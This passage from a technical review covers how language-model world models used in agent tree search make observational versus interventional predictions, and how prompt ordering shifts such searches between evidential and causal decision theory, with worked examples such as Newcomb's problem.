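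This observational prediction is about reports of clicks rather than the clicks themselves, so randomising the action would remove confounding but would not correct the prediction. If a coin flip decided which customers clicked, 20% of the clicks would produce an error, but 96% of the reports would describe one.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) discusses this problem as *reporting bias*. Writers leave out what readers already know and describe what is unusual, so texts contain too few likely events and too many unlikely ones. The way texts enter a dataset can also create correlations between unrelated facts. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, found that two early language models favoured different gender pronouns depending on the date or place in a sentence. Similarly, if complaints about small shops reach the web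 only when the loss was dramatic, a model may learn that small shops handle deletions badly.

Earlier studies had found that small models amplify reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects, and the results suggested that very large models can overcome certain types of this bias. Colours are easier to learn than the results of clicks, because some text does state the usual colour of a banana. The 3,996 customers who deleted their accounts and wrote nothing left no text for a model of any size to learn from.

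### An instructed model answers a question

Developers further train most current models to follow instructions, so a designer can ask, "What happens if I click Delete account?" The training text contains manuals, support pages and test reports that answer such questions. The sentence "You cannot delete an account with an unpaid invoice" describes how the shop responds to a click, regardless of who clicks or why. A model that has learned this sentence has interventional information, even though it learned the sentence by predicting text.

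*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on choosing experiments with a language model, argues that the patterns in scientists' wording follow real causes because scientists write to state causal claims and understood the causes they wrote about. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "intervention" has a textual sense in this kind of work, which differs from manipulating the process that generates the data. The model works out what would follow from a described change, and nobody makes the change to check.

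A continuation that predicts an action's result mixes interventional and observational information. The manual supplies the rule, but to predict an error the model also needs to know what share of accounts have unpaid invoices. If it estimates that share from complaints in forums, it will get the probability wrong even though the rule is correct. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that determining the effects of interventions requires both causal assumptions and the right observed frequencies. A model with perfect causal knowledge may therefore still predict those effects incorrectly if its frequencies are wrong.

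The rule can also be wrong for this click. It may come from another shop's manual or an old version of the site, and some causal statements in the training text are false.

### A model fine-tuned on logs predicts the next page

Developers can also fine-tune a model on interaction logs, where each record contains a page, an action and the page that followed. The world model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, conditions on the whole interaction history as well as the current action.

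Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows what such a model learns. If h is the history, a the action and o the next observation, the probability of a log entry splits into two factors:

p(a, o | h) = π(a | h) · p(o | h, a)

If a log records each action before its result, training on it produces p(a | h), the behaviour policy, and p(o | h, a), which predicts the result o of action a given the history h. If the log puts the result before the action, the same training instead produces p(o | h), which predicts what will happen next, and p(a | h, o), which predicts which action must have caused it. Neither of these predicts what a candidate action would do.

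Even in the right order, the second factor is an observational prediction. The shop's complete logs contain 200 errors in 4,200 clicks on Delete account, so a model perfectly trained on them predicts an error with probability 4.8%. This underestimates the risk, which the forum greatly overstated, because most customers who would have seen the error knew not to click.

Whether a real model has this problem depends on who produced its logs. Li and colleagues describe several sources:

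- Some developers run expert agents, ordinary agents or random explorers in the real environment. One project, WebWorld, collected 1.06 million sequences from the real web this way.
- One method builds a simulator of users by swapping the roles in 384,000 existing human conversations.
- In a method called Simia, a language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, which produced over 90,000 transitions without any contact with a real environment.

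If an agent chose its actions using only the history in the log, the conditions from the formal analysis hold, and its logs can be used to make interventional predictions for the actions it tried often enough. Human conversations may not meet these conditions, since people act on things they never type. A model trained on Simia's transitions learns another language model's predictions, including any reporting bias in them.

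Logs may also contain few or no clicks on "Delete account", because a careful developer would stop an exploring agent from making them. If there are none, the positivity condition that Yu lists fails.

The recorded page also may not show everything the action did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change a computer's state without producing informative output. A model that learns to predict a blank line after the deletion is correct about that step, and makes a mistake only if it later predicts that the file opens.

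Li and colleagues report that several world models predict only a short description of what changed on a web page, because a full page can run to thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). If the program then predicts the following step from that description alone, it is using a partial model, which Rezende and colleagues showed can be confounded. In one comparison of formats, descriptions of changes also degraded fastest as the planning horizon grew, though the comparison did not establish why.

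### A model writes a program and the search runs it

In the designs described so far, the language model predicts each state itself. It can instead write a simulator once, which the search then runs. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a Python function, step(s, a), that returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. The method also uses MCTS to write the program. Each node is a draft, and the model can add lines, fix a bug or correct a wrong transition. The finished simulator runs ten thousand to a million times faster than querying a language model for each prediction.

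When the action is "click Delete account", the shop's program might return an error if an invoice is unpaid and delete the account otherwise. The search sets the action as an input, and changing it leaves the invoice as it was. For a given state, the program's prediction is therefore interventional by construction, but the program may not match how the shop actually behaves.

Dainese and colleagues count a program as correct if it reproduces every transition in a set of logs, typically five random runs and five moderately successful ones. This test cannot catch wrong predictions about actions missing from the logs. A written description of the environment helps because it can include rules that the logs don't show.

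The method also assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the state contains everything relevant. The shop breaks this assumption because two customers can click the same button on identical pages and get different results, and no function of the page and the action can reproduce both. The program needs a variable for the unpaid invoice, and someone has to set its value or probability. The model's code gives the right answer if it randomly assigns an unpaid invoice to 20% of accounts, but it predicts an error with probability 0 if it never assigns one.

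In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write simulators for Atari games whose screens hide some of the relevant conditions. They test each simulator by running every candidate action from one saved moment of the real game, in both the game and the program, and checking whether the player ends up at exactly the same position. Unlike replaying logs, this compares interventions directly, including actions the planner would not have chosen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game, the predictions for the chosen actions matched 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. The test requires an environment that can return to a saved moment, which a live shop cannot do.

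### Can passive text teach causes?

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about causes from reading text alone. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models cannot be causal. They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observational data alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. But they also point out that text can contain the causal assumptions that such data lack.

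Across countries, chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates have a real correlation of 0.79. In a simplified version of this example, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability 1/2 and, independently, has many laureates with probability 1/2, while other countries have neither. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates. But if a government made its people eat chocolate, the probability of many laureates would stay at 1/4, the share among all countries. Someone who had read that wealth causes both, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes, could correct the estimate from 1/2 to 1/4 without running an experiment.

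Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models give correct causal answers only when the fact was in the training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They compare such a model to a parrot. To prove the conjecture, they would have to identify the process that put causal facts into the training text and show that reciting those facts best satisfies the training objective. They consider both steps close to infeasible, so they tested only whether models of the time gave correct answers. A correct answer is consistent with both the conjecture and the view that the model has learned something more general.

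A search needs only accurate predictions, so a model that correctly recites a shop's rule about invoices is good enough, even if it doesn't understand the rule. The conjecture that the model only recites text is more worrying for cases that no text describes, such as an unusual deletion form on an unfamiliar site.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that passive text teaches P(Y | X), whereas a world model corresponds to P(Y | do(X)) by construction because it takes the action as a separate input. A model trained on the shop's logs is a counterexample, since it takes the click as a separate input and still predicts 4.8% instead of 20%. Alaswad and colleagues concede that a world model trained on passive data can learn spurious correlations.

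Their experiment also counts against a strict version of the claim. They wrote the rules of a game, FLUX, entirely in ordinary language and then built a simulator from them. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models that played from the text won 11%. The rules were enough to build the simulator, so the text must have contained the effects of the moves. The language models made invalid moves and failed to track the state. Unlike the agents, they had no training in the game, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of an explicit state from the benefit of training.

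*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) disputes the assumption that passive data must be observational. Experimental results are still experimental when someone else reads about them, and the internet has many accounts, such as those of debugging, in which people changed something, watched what happened and explained why.

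The first experiment used systems of five variables with causal links that changed in every episode. An agent learned by imitating an expert who set each variable in turn, watched the others, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. Variable D never affected variable E, directly or indirectly, in the training examples, but it strongly affected E in the tests. The agent discovered the new link by experimenting and used it to earn nearly the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched rules based on correlations.

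Another experiment is closer to the question about text. The object that earned a reward differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from their actions and rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned shape. When the features later appeared on separate objects, those agents chose by shape, and agents trained on explanations about colour or texture chose by those features. Lampinen and colleagues also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model four worked examples of such experiments, in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could then solve experiments where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

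In the first experiment, the agent learned a strategy for discovering what an action does, but it still had to act to use it. A follow-up showed that watching was not enough. A tree-search agent needs a correct prediction before it tries an action. For example, it simulates a click on "Delete account" because it must not try the click. A good strategy for experimenting does not supply that prediction, so these results do not show that an agent can do what tree search requires.

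*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tests whether a model uses interventional evidence when it has some. Xun trained small models from scratch on numerical records from artificial worlds. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden factor made X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raised Y. Each prompt contained four records and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. All the training questions in this comparison were interventional.

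| Records in training and test prompts | Correct direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result with observations only is expected, because the records did not reveal the hidden factor and Xun had picked test worlds where the correlation points the wrong way. The result with mixed prompts is more informative, because the models still often followed the correlation even though half of the records showed directly what setting X does. Doubling the number of interventions in the prompt did not help, but when Xun removed the observations without retraining the model, the model gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations in the prompt suppressed that ability. A version with 0.93 billion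 parameters showed the same pattern, reversing the direction in about 32% of worlds with mixed prompts and 6% with interventions only.

These models had no manuals in their training data, so the result may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text. If it does, a designer should be careful with examples in the prompt. Twenty past sessions in which customers deleted their accounts without trouble could outweigh a support page that explains the rule about invoices.

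Text can therefore contain interventional knowledge, and models can learn some of it. The theorem about observational data does not rule this out, because it assumes that the data contain no causal statements. But the training objective does not guarantee that a model will use this knowledge when predicting the result of a particular click. Zhu likewise says that ordinary language pretraining does not ensure reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over many steps.

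### Why two branches can differ by luck

Even if every probability is interventional and correct, the difference between two branches may have nothing to do with their actions. Suppose the agent can click Delete account or send a request through the help form, and the model correctly predicts that the shop will close the account with probability 0.8 after the click and 0.7 after the request. For each branch, the program samples one continuation:

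| Click | Help form | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Closed | Refused | 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Refused | Closed | 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Refused | Refused | 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06 |

The worse action looks better in 14% of cases. More rollouts reduce this error, but slowly. With 20 rollouts per action, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, larger than the true difference of 0.1. Always taking the most probable continuation removes the randomness but also hides the difference, because the model then predicts a closed account in both branches.

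The model may write about an owner with an unpaid invoice in one branch and an owner who owes nothing in the other, but whether the real owner has an unpaid invoice does not depend on the agent's action. The two branches are therefore not strict counterfactuals, which would keep the case and its chance events the same.

### Sharing the random numbers

A program can make the branches more comparable by using the same random numbers in both. In the *Gumbel-max* method, the program gives each possible next token t a random number g(t) from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the highest value of

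log p(t) + g(t)

This selects each token with exactly its probability p(t), so a single branch looks like ordinary sampling. But the program can store the random numbers and reuse them after a different prompt.

Suppose the next token is either "closed" or "refused", and both branches use the same random numbers, 0.1 for "closed" and 1.3 for "refused". After the click, "closed" scores log 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.12 and "refused" scores log 0.2 + 1.3 = −0.31, so the account is closed. After the request through the form, "closed" scores log 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.26 and "refused" scores log 0.3 + 1.3 = 0.10, so the shop refuses. With two possible outcomes and shared random numbers, the form never succeeds where the click fails, and the branches differ in only 10% of cases. The variance of the estimated difference falls from 0.37 to 0.09 per pair of rollouts, so the search needs about a quarter as many rollouts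 for the same precision.

In separate 2025 papers, Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. used this method to generate what they call counterfactual outputs of language models. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to using the method to define "counterfactual" in general. Beckers argues that one can find out what a model might have written after another prompt by running it on that prompt. On this view, the sampling is genuinely random, and the first output contains no information about what the second would have been.

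Much of the objection concerns a property called *counterfactual stability*. It excludes an alternative output unless the change of prompt multiplied its probability by a larger factor than that of the actual output. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with all numbers equally likely under both prompts, and the first run gives 1. Stability requires the counterfactual answer to be 1, whereas a new run gives 1 with probability 1/1,000. Beckers accepts that this preference for similar outputs can be useful, for example for comparing models with fewer samples. It is harmful when someone wants to find a small change of prompt that would have produced a very different answer.

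The Gumbel-max method also adds assumptions beyond stability. In one example, the observed output is impossible under the new prompt, and the other two outputs have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The method changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although Beckers finds nothing in the observed output that justifies the change.

Many other ways of sharing random numbers fit the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals, so the model's probabilities cannot determine which counterfactual is right. In the shop example, if the click closed the account, the probability that the form would also have closed it could be anything from 62.5% to 87.5%, depending on how the two outcomes are linked. Gumbel-max gives the highest value, 87.5%, and a fresh run gives 70%.

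Both definitions describe what the language model would have written, but an agent needs to know what the shop would have done. The random numbers that pick tokens do not correspond to invoices, server faults or a support worker's mood. Beckers also limits the argument for rerunning the model to language models, where every token depends on all the preceding text. In sequential decision problems, the next state may depend only on the current one and hidden variables may be missing, so a new run is no longer equivalent to a counterfactual.

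Shared random numbers can still usefully reduce noise, since the search only has to find which action is better on average. The benefit shrinks once the texts diverge. If one branch contains an extra word, the random numbers for the twelfth token apply to different parts of the two sentences. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated worlds with several agents, notes a similar problem in game engines. Even with a fixed stream of random numbers, an edited copy of a game may use them in a different order from the original. The benchmark therefore includes placebo edits, which are negligible or irrelevant to the mechanism being tested, and measures how much they change the forecasts. A designer could test a tree search the same way, by adding a branch in which the agent clicks an empty part of the page and checking how far its value differs from that of doing nothing.

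## Whether the search decides evidentially or causally

A prediction leads to an action only after the program has compared the candidate actions and picked one. Philosophers dispute which of two rules is rational for this step. Both rules pick the action with the highest expected utility, where utility, much like reward, is a number for how good an outcome is. *Evidential decision theory* calculates expected utility by treating the action as evidence, while *causal decision theory* treats it as an intervention.

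Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two rules for a world with a hidden state s. If a is the action, e what the agent then observes and u(e) its utility, the rules maximise

- evidential: Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)
- causal: Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The formulas differ only in the last factor, as in the back-door adjustment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal rule takes the dependence of outcomes on acts "to be causal rather than merely evidential".

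Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half the population has it, and 80% of infected people pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting is worth 1 and the infection −10. Under the evidential rule, petting is worth 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7 and walking past is worth 0.2 · (−10) = −2, so the agent walks past. Under the causal rule, the chance of infection is 0.5 either way, so petting is worth −4 and walking past −5, and the agent pets the kitten. Petting doesn't cause infection, so the evidential agent gives up 1 without reducing its chance of being infected.

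### From a sequence model to a decision rule

A forum post, *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, argues that a planner built on a sequence model decides evidentially. A designer trains the model on records of states, actions and rewards, where each reward entry includes the total reward still expected. The program puts each possible action into the prompt and takes the one with the highest predicted total. This total is E[utility | action], so the program picks the action that is the best evidence of high utility.

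Tree search adds more steps to the same loop. If every predicted state in a search like RAP is an observational prediction, the values backed up to the root are also estimates of E[utility | action]. The post suggests that a designer could get a causal agent by training the model to treat its own actions as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues propose, and then running the same loop.

The prompt used to score a state can also affect which decision rule the search follows. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to earn a high score from an overseer. It found that their behaviour can follow either the agent's own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to calculate an action's expected utility, depending on the situation. In a tree search, the model that rates a step acts as the overseer. If the scoring prompt mentions the action, the model can treat the action as evidence when rating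 the step, even if the transition predictions are interventional.

### A shift between training and use

Caspar Oesterheld also wrote a long reply to the forum post. It accepts that maximising E[utility | action] looks evidential, but disputes that the prize-or-frog error has much to do with decision theory. Let X be the box with the prize, A the box opened and U the utility. The expert in the training data saw X, but the agent does not. The model is therefore answering questions about a situation that differs from the one it learned from, which machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift:

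- in training: P(X, U | A) = P(X | A) · P(U | A, X)
- in use: P′(X, U | A) = P(X) · P(U | A, X)

Anyone who knows that the agent chooses without seeing X can write down the second line without any notion of cause. An evidential agent that maximises E′[U | A] then values opening a box blind at 0, as do(A) does. On this view the do-operator is a concise way to specify the new situation, and calculating with it does not commit an agent to causal decision theory. The two theories give different answers only if, when the agent is in use, the outcome still depends statistically on the action without being caused by it. Oesterheld adds that the method of Ortega and colleagues takes the causal graph as given, so a designer cannot use it to find out whether a third factor causes both action and utility or lies on the causal path between them.

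The reply also appeals to the *tickle defence*, an older argument that evidential decision theory, properly applied, gets cases like the kitten right. Suppose the parasite works by causing a craving to pet the kitten, which 80% of infected and 20% of healthy people feel, and nearly everyone acts on it. An agent that notices the craving knows it has an 80% chance of infection. Petting adds no evidence beyond that, so petting is worth 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.8 · (−10) = −8. Without the craving, petting is worth −1 and abstaining −2. The evidential agent therefore pets the kitten in both cases, as the causal agent does.

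In a search with a language model, this defence shows that the rule is not at fault, but the model's prediction is still wrong. The people in the records had the craving, but the agent doesn't, and the prompt doesn't include the fact that a search program picked the action. In the shop example, a model trained on the logs predicts an error with probability 4.8%, but an evidential agent that took into account how it chooses would arrive at 20%. A designer could state in the prompt that the agent cannot read the reminder emails, but the model would still have to adjust its estimate by the right amount.

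### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case of a dependence that survives. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let p be the probability that the opaque box is full.

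| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.9 · 1,000,000 = 900,000 | 1,000,000p |
| Both boxes | 0.9 · 1,000 + 0.1 · 1,001,000 = 101,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |

The evidential agent takes one box, while the causal agent takes both because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 whatever p is. The rules disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance, since the evidential agent prefers one box once the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

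Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility an agent gets from following it. By that standard, the evidential rule does better than the causal rule here but worse in the kitten example, and they conclude that neither is the final answer. Many philosophers reject this standard and hold that taking both boxes is rational even if those who do it end up poorer.

### The order in which the model writes the facts

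A short calculation shows what happens when a search with a language model faces Newcomb's problem, a case that neither the forum post nor Everitt and colleagues cover. Suppose the model has learned perfectly from the records of 1,000 people. The opaque box was full for 450 of the 500 people who took only that box, and for 50 of the 500 who took both.

One program has the model write the contents of the opaque box into the root state before the search branches. The model writes "full" half the time. Both branches start from the same text, so if the box is full, taking both boxes earns 1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box earns 1,000,000. If it is empty, the two choices earn 1,000 and 0. The search therefore always takes both boxes.

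Another program adds the action to the prompt before querying the model about the opaque box's contents. The model writes "full" 90% of the time after "the agent takes only the opaque box" and 10% of the time after "the agent takes both boxes". The average payoffs are 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so the search selects one box.

The model is identical in the two programs, and so is the joint probability it assigns to each pair of content and action:

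P(content) · P(action | content) = P(action) · P(content | action)

A search tries every action itself, so it discards whichever factor generates the action. If the content comes before the action, the search discards P(action | content) and keeps P(content), which is the causal calculation. If the action comes first, it discards P(action) and keeps P(content | action), which is the evidential one. A designer can therefore switch the agent between the two decision theories by moving a sentence in the prompt to change this order.

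The proposal step can interfere with this. If the program samples candidate actions from the same model after writing "full", each sample has a 10% chance of being "take both boxes". With five samples, that action is missing from 59% of the trees, and the search takes one box because it has no alternative.

Everitt and colleagues prove a parallel result without language models. They move the uncertainty about the box from the hidden state into chance events that follow the action, leaving the probabilities of all actions and observations unchanged. The evidential agent chooses as before, but the causal agent may change its choice because it no longer has a hidden state to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues say it is an open question which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. In a text-based search, the layout of the prompt determines this, even if the designer hasn't thought about it.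 RAP and similar designs put the known state before the action and let the model fill in the rest afterwards, so they treat facts in the state description causally and omitted facts evidentially.

No order is right for every task. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box caused the prize to be in it, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, and a program that fixed the content first would be wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the estimate of 900,000 assumes that the predictor is as accurate for the agent as it was for the 1,000 people, at 90%. If the predictor relied on human habits that the search does not share, the agent's choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and both rules favour taking both boxes.

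### Predictions that no trial corrects

An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted utility may never discover that a prediction is wrong. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its model correctly predicts $5 for taking the five but wrongly predicts $0 for taking the ten. The agent takes the five, receives $5 as predicted, and never tests its prediction about the ten.

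Evidential decision theory has particular trouble with actions the agent is certain not to take. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* notes that Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory defines the probability of an outcome given an action as P(outcome and action) / P(action). If the agent is certain not to take the ten, this ratio is 0/0, so the definition allows any prediction about what would happen if it did. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

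More search does not help. The UCT rule makes MCTS return to neglected branches, but each visit to the ten-dollar branch queries the same model and gets the same $0. To correct the estimate, the agent has to actually take the ten. Oesterheld's reply describes the standard remedy, which is to train the model while the agent chooses at random among all the actions, perhaps with probabilities in proportion to the predicted utilities. Strictly proportional probabilities would fail here because the agent would never try an action with a predicted utility of 0, so every action needs a minimum probability. Suppose the agent takes the ten in 5% of rounds and each time moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it received. After seven trials, which take about 140 rounds on average, the estimate is 10 · (1 − 0.9⁷), or about $5.20, and the agent switches to the ten.

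In Newcomb-like problems, exploration also changes which rule the agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study settings where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the other box is worth 5. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so at any fixed p, taking both looks better by 5. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

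Their learners estimate a value for each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring, ends up with accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it selects is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. When the agent experiments with taking one box, that box is almost always empty because the predictor has already responded to the agent's usual policy of taking both.

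In a problem called Death in Damascus, some learners never settle on a policy. An agent picks one of two cities, and Death waits in the city predicted from the agent's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it rates best in all but a shrinking share of rounds never mixes its choices equally, so it cannot converge.

These results depend on a predictor that responds to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that if it instead forecasts each individual action with fixed accuracy, including the experimental ones, the problem becomes an ordinary one, and a learner would find that one box pays more. Their proofs also cover only learners without a world model, so they do not directly apply to tree search. The mechanism would still affect a world model retrained on the agent's own logs. Within the logs of a single policy, a random action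 is independent of the box's content, so the model predicts the same content after either action and the search takes both boxes. If the logs of different policies are pooled, the action and the content become correlated again. For example, if half the logs come from an agent with p = 0.9 and half from one with p = 0.1, the box is full in 82% of the one-box records and 18% of the others, and a search using a model trained on them takes one box.

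Valuing whole policies would avoid the conflict, since 5 + 5p is highest at p = 1. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems.

### Decisions with several steps

An evidential agent that makes more than one decision must also decide how much of its future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define an *action-evidential* agent, which conditions each prediction on the history and its next action, and a *policy-evidential* agent, which conditions on everything it plans to do, including its responses to observations it may never make. The causal rule has only one version, because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about earlier events.

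Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. With a 90% accurate predictor and even odds of a full box, their formulas give these values:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 900,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 101,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 900,000 | 900,000 | 500,000 |
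| Don't look, take both | 101,000 | 101,000 | 501,000 |

A tree search that adds each action to the prompt before predicting its result is action-evidential. At the nodes after looking, the prompt includes the box's contents, so taking both boxes is better by 1,000, and backup gives looking a value of 501,000. Not looking is worth 900,000, so the search refuses the free information. The causal agent is indifferent to looking because it takes both boxes either way.

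A program that writes a complete plan into the prompt and then asks for the outcome is closer to the policy-evidential agent. It assigns a value of 900,000 to "look, then take one box", although an agent that had seen the money would take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues rule out such plans by allowing only those that the agent would still follow at each later step. This condition also rules out plans in which the agent resolves to do something very improbable if it rains, so that the plan itself becomes evidence of dry weather. A search that chooses afresh at every node meets the condition, but a program that only scores finished plans may not.

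A causal agent can end up taking one box if it commits early enough. In another variant, the agent can buy a contract for $300,000 before the forecast is made, and the contract fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing makes taking one box the better choice and causes the predictor to fill that box, so the causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000, compared with an expected $501,000 if it refuses. The evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they don't buy the contract.

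### Tasks where the rules agree

The action-evidential and causal rules choose the same action wherever the observational and interventional predictions agree, as in Blocksworld or when running a test suite on known code. The rules also agree in tasks with hidden facts if the agent's predictions correctly reflect how it chooses, as in the unpaid invoice example. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle which theory is right.

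Evidential and causal search are likely to disagree when others have formed expectations about the agent. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If a car chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers would not know which to expect, and careful driving might well look best. Once people know that a widely sold model is always careful, they cut in front of it more often. Similarly, an online seller could raise its opening price after learning that a shopping agent accepts first offers.

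Copies of the same agent are a more extreme case. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two isolated players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player's choice is good evidence of the other's, conditional probabilities can favour cooperation while causal probabilities favour defection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When two negotiating agents run on the same model and search code, the search defects if the prompt fixes the other agent's move before branching, but it can cooperate if the prompt has the model predict that move after branching.

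## What controlled experiments with known causes found

An experimenter who builds an artificial world knows what every action in it does, and so can measure how far a model's predictions are from the truth. Douglas and colleagues did this for both self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence, using small Decision Transformers, which are sequence models trained on records of play that include the result. To make the model play, a program puts the desired result at the start of the sequence, and the model continues with the moves.

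### A padlock and a board game

One of the games is a padlock with 15 switches, which opens when all of them match a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The players in the training records know the code, so they never need more than 15 flips. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The model can learn the ten fixed digits from the records, but it can't use them to work out the other five in a new game.

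The lock opens when an expert finishes flipping the last switches. The model learns this pattern and applies it to flips it chose itself without knowing the code. Douglas and colleagues describe the error in a smaller version with three unknown digits. Flipping those three switches one after another tries only four of the eight combinations, yet the model then predicts with almost 100% confidence that the lock is open.

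The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability of an open lock and the correct one. After training on the experts, the divergence was 1.386, the same as for a model that is certain of an event whose true probability is 25%. The model then played games itself and was trained further on them, with each game labelled by whether the lock had really opened. The divergence fell to 0.177, the same as for a model that gives that 25% event a probability of 53%.

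Retraining improved the model's predictions but hardly changed how well it played. The model found the right code in 16.3% of games before retraining and 17.1% after, while a model trained only on random flips found it in 0.05%. The model had learned the fixed digits from the expert records, and retraining could not reveal the random ones. A tree search could gain more from the improved predictions, since it uses them to compare actions.

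The other game, tic-tac-toe, tests for predictor-policy incoherence. The model learned from all 255,168 possible games, most of which contain poor moves, and then played to win against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining on its own games and to 0.83 after a second. The measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round but rose to 4.63 after the second. This is consistent with the retraining theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it leaves open whether the model played better because it had become more coherent.

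### An error that more records do not remove

Song and Cai study agents that work with several connected modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. Their main theorem concerns the best predictor that anyone could learn from the records, F. Let X be the next state of a module, x the current state, a the action, and m(x, a) the average next state when the agent sets the action itself. The predictor's expected squared error under intervention is then

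E‖X − F(x, a)‖² = E‖X − m(x, a)‖² + E‖m(x, a) − F(x, a)‖²

The term E‖X − m‖² is the randomness of the outcome, which no predictor can remove. The term E‖m − F‖² is the error that comes from having learned from observation. In a linear system with a hidden factor, Song and Cai show that the total error is at least γ²‖Vμ‖². Here γ is the strength of the hidden factor's influence on the outcome, V describes how that influence enters, and μ is the change in the factor's average when the agent sets the action instead of observing it. For example, if γV is 3 and μ is 2, the prediction is off by 6 on average and the squared error is at least 36, however many records the predictor has seen.

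They tested this in a synthetic system by comparing a sequence model with a model that received the true causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the sequence model's mean squared error grew from 0.043 to 16.309, so its typical error rose from about 0.2 to about 4. The causal model's mean squared error stayed near 0.040. The gap between the two models grew from 1.26 to 4.76 as rollouts lengthened. It shrank from 0.254 to 0.132 when the observed variables revealed more about the hidden factor, which supports the argument of Ortega and colleagues that informative observations reduce self-delusion. Lengthening the chain of modules had a less regular effect, with gaps of 3.39 at one step, 4.12 at four, 3.31 at six and 4.24 at eight.

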